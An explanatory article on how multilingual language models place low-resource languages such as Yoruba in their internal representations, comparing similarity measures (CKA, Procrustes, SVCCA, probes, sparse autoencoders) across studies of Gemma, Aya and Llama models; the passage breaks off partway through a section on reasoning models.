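# Why low-resource languages such as Yoruba sit apart inside language models

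## What does it mean for a language to be near or far inside a model?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers set during training. The way it organizes those languages normally arises during training rather than from the developers' design, so researchers have to measure it afterwards. They commonly find that sentences with the same meaning have similar internal representations in different languages, at least in the middle of the network. In several studies, this holds less well for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, however many people speak them. Researchers describe such languages as distant, disjoint or late, but these words refer to several different measurements, which can give conflicting results for the same language in the same model.

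Yoruba, a frequent example of a low-resource language, belongs to the Niger-Congo family, the largest language family in Africa. It has three tones, which careful writers mark with accents. *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2025) puts the number of speakers at about 50 million, mostly in Nigeria, with others in Benin, Togo and the diaspora. Yoruba has far more speakers than Danish, but the paper classes it as low-resource because corpora and basic software for it are scarce. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, is 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. German and Chinese are among the languages with the most text on the web, and Yoruba has far less than either.

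### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama-2's list has 32,000 entries. Each entry has its own vector (a row of numbers), and the vectors for the sentence's tokens go into the first layer of the network.

A layer is one round of computation. For each token it combines information from that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the vector already there:

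h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

Here h(i, j) is the vector for token i after layer j, called the token's *hidden state*, and f is the computation that layer j performs, which differs from layer to layer. The largest Llama-2 model has 80 layers, and each hidden state consists of 8,192 numbers, so we can picture a token as a point that moves through a space of 8,192 dimensions in 80 steps. After the last step, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token on the list, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

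"Near" and "far" describe where a model's hidden states for one language lie relative to its hidden states for another. When a model processes an English sentence and its Yoruba translation, each layer produces a set of hidden states for each sentence, and both sets are points in the same space. Their relative positions change from layer to layer.

### The three-stage picture

Most current work starts by dividing the network roughly into three parts. In the early layers, hidden states depend heavily on the language of the input. In the middle layers, translations of the same sentence have similar hidden states, and this region is called the *shared space*. In the last layers, hidden states move back towards the words of the language the model is about to write.

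Wendler and colleagues supplied much of the evidence for this. They gave Llama-2 prompts with one obvious next word, such as a short list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending in "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. Then they applied the model's final conversion step to hidden states from intermediate layers, as if the computation had ended there. This technique, the *logit lens*, gives a next-word prediction for each layer. When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, the predictions from the first 40 layers spread probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word had the highest probability. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

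Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because English dominated the training data. They do not claim that the model translates everything into English. Most of a middle-layer hidden state lies in directions that have little to do with any output word, and the logit lens cannot show what is in them.

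*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general version of the idea, named after a neuroscience theory in which a central hub integrates information from separate "spokes" such as vision and hearing. Wu and colleagues directly compared the hidden states for 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, without using the logit lens. Translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, and the margin was widest in the middle layers. This held in two models trained mainly on English, in Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, and in BLOOM, trained on a fairly balanced mixture. Under the logit lens, English input to Baichuan-2 passed through states close to Chinese words. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, although translations still had similar hidden states there. A shared space therefore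 need not be an English one. Wu and colleagues also used the dominant language to alter hidden states in the shared space, and the output for other inputs changed predictably, which is some evidence that the models use this space.

In a later paper, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in two of the models it mostly did not for grammatical words such as articles and prepositions. For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the broadest language coverage of the four, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make their key decisions in a space close to English. This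 is a stronger claim than the "concept space" of Wendler and colleagues, and the two groups have not resolved the difference.

The evidence so far comes from languages with plenty of text. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) studied Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with much less. They trained a 32-layer Llama-2 model further on each language, but updated only some of its layers. When they updated only the layers nearest the output, the model learned to translate single words into Javanese but barely improved at translating out of it. Updating only the layers nearest the input had the opposite effect. These results fit a division in which early layers process the input language and late layers produce the output language. They don't show how fully Javanese or Yoruba shares the middle layers with other languages.

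### How researchers measure the distance

A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so their hidden states cannot be matched one to one. Researchers usually reduce each sentence to a single vector per layer instead. Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, average the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, while Wu and colleagues keep only the hidden state of the last token. Results from the two methods are not strictly interchangeable.

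Suppose we do this for n English sentences and their Yoruba translations. Let X be the table of English sentence vectors, one per row, and Y the table of Yoruba sentence vectors in the same order.

The simplest measure is the distance between the two languages' average hidden states, ‖mean(Y) − mean(X)‖. The vector mean(Y) − mean(X) is called the *offset*. If the offset is large compared with the spread of each language, a plot of the hidden states will show two separate clouds. The offset does not describe how sentences are arranged within each cloud.

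Cosine similarity works on individual pairs. For a sentence vector x and its translation y,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Raw values are hard to interpret. If the hidden states of one language crowd into a narrow cone (*degeneration*), any two of its sentences will have a high cosine whether or not they are related. This is why Wu and colleagues subtract the average cosine of non-matching sentences and look at what remains.

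Three other measures compare the overall arrangement of the sentences. They come from research on comparing separate neural networks, and they vary mainly in which differences between arrangements do not affect the score.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is the best known. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The first step is centring: subtract the language average from every row, so that both clouds sit at the origin. Next, compute how similar each sentence is to every other sentence in the same language. Finally, compare the two resulting patterns. In the common linear version this comes down to

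CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred patterns. It runs from 0 to 1. An offset has no effect on it, and neither does rotating one of the clouds or enlarging it evenly.

*Orthogonal Procrustes* looks for the best rotation (reflections also count) and measures what is left over. It finds the rotation R that makes ‖XR − Y‖ as small as possible. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set out in their survey, the plain version is sensitive to an offset, so one has to centre the data first if the offset is not of interest. Said and Shock do so, and turn the remainder into a score on which 1 is a perfect match:

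P = 1 − ‖XR − Y‖² / ( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² )

*SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) allows still more freedom. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) designed it to work in two steps. The first keeps only the directions along which the hidden states vary most, usually enough to cover 99% of the variance. The second finds a weighted combination of the English directions and one of the Yoruba directions that correlate as strongly as possible across the n sentences, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations. Because the weights are free, the second step can stretch and skew the directions kept as well as rotate them. Said and Shock use a variant that averages the five highest correlations and subtracts the score for randomly shuffled pairs.

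The last measure is more practical and uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as its input. Said and Shock trained one to tell whether an English sentence was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark, then applied it unchanged to other languages. Its accuracy on those languages is the *probe transfer*, and guessing would give 25%. If the English probe fails on a language but a probe trained on that language succeeds, the information is present in the hidden states but laid out differently. Said and Shock point out that even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

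### A worked example

An invented example with two dimensions and three sentences shows how much these measures can differ. The English sentences A, B and C lie at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), so their average is (0, 0). The probe gives any new point the label of the nearest English point. Three imaginary languages each have translations of the same sentences.

In the shifted language every point has moved by (5, 5), so the sentences lie at (6, 5), (5, 6) and (4, 4). The two languages are far apart, since their averages differ by about 7.1 while no two English sentences are more than 2.3 apart. Centring, which subtracts each language's average from its points, makes the two sets coincide exactly and raises the Procrustes score P from 0.05 to 1.

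In the rotated language, the points are turned 90 degrees about the origin, to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Their average is the same as in English, so there is no offset, and Procrustes matches them perfectly by turning them back. The English probe mislabels all three points. It labels the translation of A as B, because that point is exactly where B is in English, and it labels B as C and C as A.

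In the merged language, sentences A and B are both at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between their English positions, and C is still at (−1, −1). No shift or rotation can separate A and B again, because the model represents both at the same point. Even a probe trained on the merged language could not tell them apart.

| Measure, compared with English | Shifted | Rotated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 7.07 | 0 | 0 |
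| Average cosine of translations | 0.18 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes score, after centring | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences the English probe labels correctly | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The perfect SVCCA scores are partly due to using so few sentences. With three points in two dimensions, suitable weights can make almost anything correlate. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. SVCCA eases this problem by first reducing the number of dimensions, but scores based on a few hundred sentences and thousands of dimensions still call for caution.

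CKA's score of 0.95 for the merged language is more worrying, because two of the three sentences can no longer be told apart. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in a real model. They took the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and deleted directions of variation from its hidden states, starting with the smallest. They then compared the resulting change with the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. Measured by CKA, the change was larger than that difference only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive and negative sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Measured by Procrustes distance, the change became larger at about 85%, with the probe at 70%. The exact figures do not carry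 over to languages, since the study compared networks, but a high CKA between English and Yoruba could still hide a substantial loss of detail.

A perfect similarity score after rotation is weaker evidence that two languages share a space than it looks. Kornblith and colleagues had good reason to disregard rotations when comparing two separately trained networks, because the orientation of the axes is largely an accident of training. But inside one model, English and Yoruba pass through the same later layers with the same weights. If a later layer responds to a direction that stands for food in English, and Yoruba represents food in a rotated direction, the layer will respond to the wrong Yoruba sentences unless training has also equipped it for the Yoruba direction. Cosine similarity and probe transfer are harder tests because they compare the hidden states without rotating them first.

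Real data show the same kind of disagreement between measures. Said and Shock measured Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer model from Google. At the layer they number 19, Yoruba is about as close to English as Danish is by SVCCA score (0.68 against 0.69 for Danish), but somewhat further away by Procrustes score (0.60 against 0.79). The English probe reaches 71% accuracy on Danish and 26% on Yoruba, which is about chance.

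### "Disjoint" and "late"

A claim that a low-resource language is disjoint from the others can thus refer to an offset, a different internal structure, or a failure of probe transfer. An offset is the mildest of these, since subtracting one constant vector removes it. A difference in structure remains after any shift or rotation, and may mean that the model draws some distinctions less clearly in Yoruba than in English. Failed transfer is a test result that can have several causes. In the worked example, the shift, the rotation and the merger each made the English probe get at least one sentence wrong.

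"Late" has two meanings, which are easy to confuse because both refer to a position in a sequence. One is depth in the model. Suppose French sentences come to resemble their English translations by layer 15 of a 60-layer model, and Yoruba sentences only by layer 30. Yoruba is then late in this sense, and anyone with the finished model can check it. Because models have different numbers of layers, comparisons between them have to use relative depth, such as a quarter or half of the way through.

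The other is training time, meaning how much training it takes before the hidden states of two languages begin to match at a given layer. In a similar analysis of image-recognition networks, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer at successive points in training with its final state, and found that the layers nearest the input generally settled first. A language could join the shared space late in training and still join it at the same depth as French in the finished model. The reverse is possible too. Checking the timing requires copies of the model saved at intervals during training, which many developers never release.

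## Is Yoruba really an outlier?

Yoruba is an outlier on one measure in one model. The English probe that Said and Shock applied to layer 19 of Gemma 4 31B does no better than guessing on Yoruba, its worst result among the twelve languages they compared. On most of their other measures, Yoruba closely resembles other African languages. In studies of other models, several languages are further from English than Yoruba is.

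### Twelve languages in Gemma 4

Nine of the twelve languages are African. Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu and Wolof are Niger-Congo languages, and Hausa, Amharic and Somali are Afro-Asiatic. Said and Shock list Songhai separately. The other three, Danish, Finnish and Quechua, are controls, with Quechua as a low-resource language from outside Africa.

Combining 37 templates with 44 entities gives 1,628 English test sentences. Each entity is a city, language, food or landmark, and half are African and half Western. A typical sentence is "Bamako is situated in a region with a distinctive physical environment." Every template is used with every entity, so the corpus also includes this sentence with couscous in place of Bamako. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated all the sentences into each of the twelve languages. Said and Shock then recorded average hidden states at twelve of Gemma's 60 layers, from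 layer 4 to layer 59 (counting from zero).

A probe could identify an entity's type by memorizing that Bamako is a city, so Said and Shock trained theirs five times. Each time, they left out eight entities, one African and one Western of each type, and tested the probe only on sentences about those eight.

They also computed a direction for each language, from the average hidden state of its Western sentences to the average of its African ones. The table shows the angle between each language's direction and the English one. At 0 degrees, the model represents the contrast in the same way in both languages, and at 90 degrees the two directions have nothing in common.

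| Language | Probe, layer 4 (%) | Probe, layer 19 (%) | Probe, layer 59 (%) | Angle, layer 19 | SVCCA, layer 19 | Procrustes, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 54 | 71 | 32 | 26° | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 48 | 61 | 28 | 75° | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 34 | 55 | 26 | 42° | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Amharic | 50 | 54 | 29 | 54° | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Quechua | 37 | 51 | 26 | 51° | 0.62 | 0.50 |
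| Somali | 35 | 49 | 27 | 72° | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Hausa | 41 | 44 | 29 | 69° | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Zulu | 33 | 40 | 27 | 84° | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Songhai | 36 | 38 | 27 | 52° | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Wolof | 31 | 38 | 26 | 50° | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Igbo | 32 | 33 | 26 | 69° | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Yoruba | 29 | 26 | 27 | 76° | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Yoruba scores lowest on the probe at layers 4 and 19. Its 27% at layer 59 means little, because no language scores above 32% there. Its gap of seven percentage points to Igbo at layer 19 is also less reliable than it looks, because the five rounds test at most 40 entities in total, so the gap amounts to about three entities. The gap to Swahili amounts to 14 entities, which is much harder to explain by the choice of entities.

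Yoruba's SVCCA score is within 0.01 of the best, but so are the scores of eight other languages. With about 1,300 sentences and 40 dimensions, the shuffled pairs used as the baseline should already reach correlations of roughly 0.3. That puts 0.69 close to the highest possible score, which leaves little room for the measure to separate languages.

The Procrustes scores are more spread out. Yoruba ranks ninth of twelve, slightly below Igbo and Zulu and above Wolof, Songhai and Quechua. Quechua matches English worst on this measure, yet the English probe correctly labels about twice as many Quechua sentences as Yoruba sentences.

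Yoruba's direction makes the second-largest angle with the English one, after Zulu's. But Swahili's angle is almost as large, and the probe works well on Swahili. Said and Shock also compared these directions between pairs of languages without going through English. At layer 19, the average cosine between two African languages is 0.75, compared with 0.35 between an African language and a control. Among the three Nigerian languages, the cosine between Yoruba and Igbo is higher than the average of their cosines with Hausa at eleven of the twelve layers, by 0.12 on average. Yoruba is therefore far from English on this contrast, but so are Zulu and Swahili.

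### Why the measures disagree

The probe is a linear classifier. For each type c it computes a score from the hidden state h, using weights w_c and a constant b_c that it learned from English, and it picks the type with the highest score. Suppose that a Yoruba sentence has the same hidden state as its English translation plus a constant offset d. Its score for type c is then

w_c·(h + d) + b_c = (w_c·h + b_c) + w_c·d

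The last term is the same for every sentence. If it is much larger for food than for the other three types, the probe will label every Yoruba sentence as food. Each test round contains equal numbers of the four types, so the probe will then be right exactly 25% of the time.

The offset d has no effect on SVCCA or on Procrustes after centring, as with the shifted language in the worked example. It also doesn't affect the Africa-versus-West direction, because that direction is the difference between two averages in the same language, so d cancels out. A large offset could therefore make the probe fail completely while the other results looked normal.

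It cannot be the only difference, since the Procrustes score would then be 1 instead of 0.60. The Yoruba sentences are also arranged differently from the English ones. But those of Wolof and Songhai match English slightly less well, and the probe still reaches 38% on both. Yoruba's lower probe score must therefore come from something that has little or no effect on the Procrustes score, such as an offset or a rotation. Gemma may also distinguish the four types poorly in Yoruba while representing other parts of the sentences well. The corpus has only 37 templates, so the five correlations behind the SVCCA score could mostly reflect the wording around the entity.

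Said and Shock do not report the offset. Subtracting each language's average before applying the English probe would be an easy way to measure how much of Yoruba's result the offset explains.

### Translation quality and other confounders

The study uses machine translations that no human independently checked. If Gemini 3 Pro writes worse Yoruba than Swahili, the English probe could do worse on Yoruba even in a model that handled both languages equally well. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that it does, since an older model, Gemini 2.0, did relatively poorly on Yoruba translation and much better on Swahili than on the other African languages. But Wolof's results were about as low as Yoruba's, and the probe transfers better to Wolof, so bad translation is unlikely to be the full explanation.

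Tokenization is another possible cause, since a tokenizer that cuts Yoruba words into many small pieces changes what goes into each sentence average. Said and Shock's design does not separate this from translation quality or the amount of training text, and they decline to attribute the order of the languages to training resources. The order does not follow the amount of available text very closely. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, grouped 30 languages by their size in a large web corpus, and Yoruba, with between 100 and 500 million characters, is in a higher group than Wolof.

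The statistical tests also need care because the measurements are not independent. The 36 pairs of African languages come from only nine directions, so one odd direction affects eight pairs. Layers of the same model are not independent either, so the result for Yoruba and Igbo at eleven layers is not eleven separate confirmations. Using significance tests, Said and Shock find that African languages are closer to each other than to the controls at eight of the twelve layers, and they treat this as a description of their sample.

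### A different pattern in Aya Expanse

Said and Shock repeated part of the work on Aya Expanse 32B, a 40-layer multilingual model from Cohere. They used Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Zulu and Yoruba, with Finnish as the only control for the pairwise comparison. To compare the models, they matched layers by relative depth, from 10% to 90%, and took the median difference across the five African languages.

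Whether Aya or Gemma brings these languages closer to English depends on the measure. Aya has higher SVCCA scores at all nine depths, while Gemma has higher Procrustes scores at all nine. The English probe transfers better in Aya from the halfway point onwards. Most of the differences in angle are inconclusive. These group results do not establish that Yoruba itself does better in Aya, but they are a reason not to treat a probe score from Gemma as a property of the language.

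African languages also group less strongly in Aya. Their Africa-versus-West directions are significantly closer to each other than to Finnish at only two of eleven layers. This test is much smaller than the one on Gemma, with fewer languages and a single control. It also leaves out Igbo, so it does not include the Nigerian comparison.

### Counting features in Tiny Aya

Another way to check whether Yoruba is unusual is to count the internal components a model uses to represent it. Cohere Labs, Cohere's open-science programme, does this in its report *Inside Tiny Aya* for a 3.35-billion-parameter model that the company built for more than 70 languages.

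The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₁₆₃₈₄f₁₆₃₈₄

Each direction f is a *feature*, b is a constant vector, and most of the weights a are zero for any one token. A feature is active on a token if its weight is above zero. Some features have a recognizable meaning. The researchers found one that responds to a Javanese relative pronoun and another to ordinal numbers in six scripts.

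The autoencoder was trained on layer 28 of 36, and the model was then run on the same 1,000 or so sentences in each of 61 languages. The average Yoruba token activated about 218 features, compared with 143 for English, 103 for Hindi and 90 for Gujarati. Yoruba tied with Malagasy for the third-highest count, behind Irish at 645 and Welsh at 398.

Yoruba is near the high end of the range on this measure, but Polish has almost the same count, about 215. Polish has plenty of text, so a high count does not indicate scarce text. A high count also does not mean that the model has separate mechanisms for Yoruba, because about 76% of the features respond across many languages and scripts. Only 1.4% are specific to a single language, and more than half of those are specific to Irish or Welsh.

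Because the counts could depend on the tokenizer, the researchers checked whether languages that it cuts into smaller pieces have more active features per token. They found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (a rank correlation of −0.16), mainly because languages written in Indian scripts break into many pieces and have some of the lowest counts. The ranking still depends on the unit. When the researchers counted features per character, Gujarati moved from last place to around the middle, while Irish stayed high.

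Cohere Labs does not claim to know what a high count means. It could reflect extra computation by the model, redundancy, or an autoencoder that rebuilds some languages less efficiently than others. In a test on 30 Thai answers, the activity of Thai features was not clearly related to text quality, although so small a sample could only have revealed a strong relation. The counts also come from a single layer. The autoencoder's training data lacked six African languages, including Igbo, Hausa, Wolof and Zulu, so there is no good way to tell whether Yoruba's count is unusual for the region.

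### Languages further out

The widest comparison that scores Yoruba separately is older. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, tested nine models on 100 sentences in about 200 languages. For each sentence they checked whether its hidden state was more similar to that of its English translation than to that of any other English sentence, and also the reverse. With c(i, j) for the cosine between sentence i in the other language and English sentence j, sentence i counts as matched if

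c(i, i) > c(i, j) and c(i, i) > c(j, i) for every j ≠ i

A layer's score is the share of sentences matched. Guessing would match about one sentence in 200. The test only compares cosines with one another, so there is no need to interpret their raw values. For their table of languages, Kargaran and colleagues multiplied the score of each model's best layer by the model's accuracy on an English reading test.

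| Language | Average of nine models | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Swahili | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Hausa | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Igbo | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Zulu | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Wolof | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Yoruba | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Amharic | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Bambara | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ewe | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Oromo | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Fon | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Tigrinya | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Yoruba ranks below Swahili, Hausa, Igbo, Zulu and Wolof, as it does on Gemma 4's probe, so that result is less likely to be an accident of one corpus. The sentences here are professional-quality human translations, so the quality of Gemini's Yoruba doesn't affect the ranking. But about 30 entries in the full list rank even lower, including Tibetan, Lao and two other Niger-Congo languages, Ewe and Fon.

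These models still partly connect Yoruba with English. With the reading-test factor divided out, Llama 3.1 70B matches about 32 of the 100 Yoruba sentences, compared with 91 for Swahili and 5 for Tigrinya. The smaller Gemma 2 9B matches about 14 in Yoruba, far more than by guessing. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and a language's position can change considerably between models. For example, Amharic scores no better than Yoruba on average, but it scores far higher in Gemma 2 9B (0.48 against 0.13) and is among the African languages closest to English in Gemma 4.

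Translation quality gives a rough check based on the model's output. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) automatically scores the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's translations into English from 24 languages spoken in Africa. Yoruba ranks 17th with 48.0, well below Igbo (56.8) but above Wolof (43.6), Ewe (40.7), Oromo (40.6) and Tigrinya (38.8). By contrast, Kargaran and colleagues give Wolof a slightly higher score than Yoruba in the same model.

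Meyer and Buys measured how tightly hidden states crowd together in nine models across 30 languages. They identify only Amharic, which has its own script, as an outlier.

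## Do low-resource languages reach the shared space at a deeper layer, and do they fully join it?

*Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of languages inside a single network. It applied SVCCA, a method for measuring how similar representations are, to a translation model that covered 103 languages. Related languages clustered together in the part of the network that reads the input. Further training on one language pair changed the representations of high-resource languages, and of languages related to that pair, less than those of other languages.

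Newer studies compare languages inside general-purpose models from the first layer to the last. Most find that low-resource languages match English less well than other languages do, even in the middle layers. None clearly shows a low-resource language reaching the shared space at a deeper layer, but few were designed to look for that.

### Later or only weaker

A language that reaches the shared space late is easy to confuse with one that joins it only weakly. The invented figures below show how similar three languages are to English at five layers. The late language follows the same curve as French, but five layers deeper. The weak language has 75% of the French value at every layer.

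| Layer | French | Late language | Weak language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If a researcher counts a language as having joined the shared space once its similarity to English reaches 0.60, French joins at layer 15 and both of the other languages at layer 20. But the weak language's similarity rises and levels off at the same layers as French's, so it isn't late; it just never gets as close to English. Distinguishing a language that joins late from one that stays further away requires a curve for each language, to see whether the lower curve eventually catches up. A measurement at a single layer, or an average over many languages, can't show this.

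### Weaker responses in Gemma-2-2B

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly ten languages activate the features of a small Google model at each of its 26 layers, using ready-made sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For each feature, they collected English phrases that activated it to more than 80% of its highest recorded value, and trimmed each phrase to the token that activated the feature most and the three tokens on either side. They then machine-translated the phrases into nine other languages, producing about six million phrases in total.

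The researchers averaged the activations for each language and compared two groups. Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian made up the high-resource group, and Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam the medium-to-low one. With A for a group's average activation, the gap at a layer is

gap = 100 × (A_high − A_low) / A_high

The gap is largest at layer 6, at 26.27%. By the last layer, layer 25, it has shrunk to 19.89%, about three quarters of its peak.

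The gap persists to the end of the network, which fits a weaker response in the second group better than a late one, because a gap caused by lateness should close once those languages catch up. However, this measures how strongly features respond, not the depth at which translations begin to match. Sin and colleagues also computed cosines between English phrases and their translations. In the middle layers most languages stay above 0.8, with Malayalam and Marathi somewhat lower, and all the curves fall at both ends of the network. These are raw cosines with no baseline from unrelated phrases, so values around 0.8 are hard to interpret.

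Another problem is that each phrase was chosen because its English version activates a feature unusually strongly, so almost any translation will score lower. This affects Spanish as well as Marathi, but seven-token fragments are hard to translate, and worse translation software for the lower-resource languages would widen the gap. Sin and colleagues list translation errors among their limitations. The study also includes no African language, and Catalan and Indonesian have far more text than Yoruba.

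### Counting neighbours from other languages

Comparisons with English don't show whether two other languages are close to each other. In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by taking about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 31 languages and combining all their hidden states from a given layer into one set. For each sentence, they found the ten nearest hidden states and noted which languages these came from.

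Their *interlingual local overlap* score (ILO) combines two quantities. The *bridge* score B is the share of a language's sentences that have at least five other languages among their ten neighbours. *Reachability*, R, is the share of the other 30 languages that turn up at least once as a neighbour of any sentence in the language. The overlap score is the harmonic mean of the two:

ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

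Suppose 600 of 1,000 Javanese sentences have neighbours from five or more other languages, and 24 of the 30 other languages appear among the neighbours. Then B is 0.6, R is 0.8 and the score is 0.69. A language scores 0 if its sentences only have neighbours in that language.

Reachability is an easy test to pass, since one stray neighbour among a thousand sentences is enough for a language to count as reached. In practice, most of the variation probably comes from B. The neighbours also don't have to be translations, so a high score shows that languages are mixed together, which is weaker than matching in meaning.

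Wilie and colleagues plot the score at each layer, averaged over all the languages, so their curve shows where in the network languages mix but not whether one language mixes later than another. Their evidence for a resource gap comes from a different measure. For each pair of languages, they correlate the values of each number in the hidden state across translated sentences, then average the correlations. The average is high for pairs of high-resource languages and lower for pairs that include a low-resource language. It is also higher for languages from the same family or region.

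The size of the gap depends on the model. In the middle layers of Gemma-2 9B, the average correlation between languages is above 0.5. In Aya Expanse 8B, only pairs of high-resource languages and pairs from the same region reach that level on average. Two-dimensional plots of Aya's hidden states show separate clusters at the first and last layers. At layer 16, many languages overlap, mostly high-resource ones, while others remain outside that group. These results are evidence that some languages don't fully join the shared space, but again they don't measure whether those languages reach it at a deeper layer.

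The study by Wilie and colleagues provides little evidence about Yoruba in particular. Swahili is the only African language among the 31, and the dataset labels it as high-resource. They also point out that most of their high-resource languages are Indo-European, so some of the strong correlations within that group may come from the languages being related.

In one experiment that does bear on depth, they trained Llama-3.1 8B further on mathematics problems in one language at a time. The average overlap score dropped from about layer 4 onwards and did not return to its original level in the later layers. When the researchers froze the first 12 of the 32 layers during training, the score stayed about the same. Early layers therefore seem to be largely responsible for aligning languages, and later layers do not correct poor alignment. A language that is poorly matched a third of the way through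 may have little chance of becoming well matched later. This is an inference from deliberate damage to a model, though, and low-resource languages may behave differently.

### A probe for false premises

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish questions with a false premise from those with a true one. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, because OpenAI released it. They had human annotators flip the premise of each question in an existing set, then translated all the questions with GPT-4o and had linguists check the translations. The test set had 1,200 questions in each of eight languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao.

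A linear probe was trained for each language at each layer, using the hidden state of the question's last token, and then applied unchanged to the other seven languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, transfer is worst on average at layer 3 and best at layer 19, then gets worse again in the final layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, transfer also rises and then falls, but it peaks nearer the middle.

This is the same three-stage picture as in the first section, found with a different kind of test. But some languages remain apart even at the best layer. At layer 19, the probe trained on English is 89% accurate on English questions and 79% accurate on Khmer ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes trained on each of the other languages also have their lowest accuracy on Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer, though, work about as well on other languages as on Khmer itself.

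Xiao and colleagues conclude that English hidden states contain the features that separate true from false premises in Khmer, plus others that Khmer lacks. A probe trained on English relies on these extra features, so it loses accuracy on Khmer. If the same holds for Yoruba in Gemma 4, a probe trained on Yoruba might work on English even though one trained on English fails on Yoruba.

They also tried two corrections that don't require training the model. The first removes the offset. The second uses translated questions to fit a linear map from one language's hidden states to the other's. Both improved transfer, and the linear map closed most of the gap on average, so the separation in this model is largely regular and correctable. However, the map is very flexible, with millions of adjustable weights, and its success doesn't show that the model's own later layers make the same adjustment.

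Like the overlap score, the layer-19 peak is an average over languages, so Khmer could peak at layer 19 or several layers deeper. The 10-point loss shows a weaker match at the layer that works best on average.

### When the answer appears

The closest thing to a test of whether low-resource languages reach the shared space at a deeper layer comes from research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Each model had to reason in the language of the problem. The researchers then cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for the answer immediately, to see how much the model had worked out internally.

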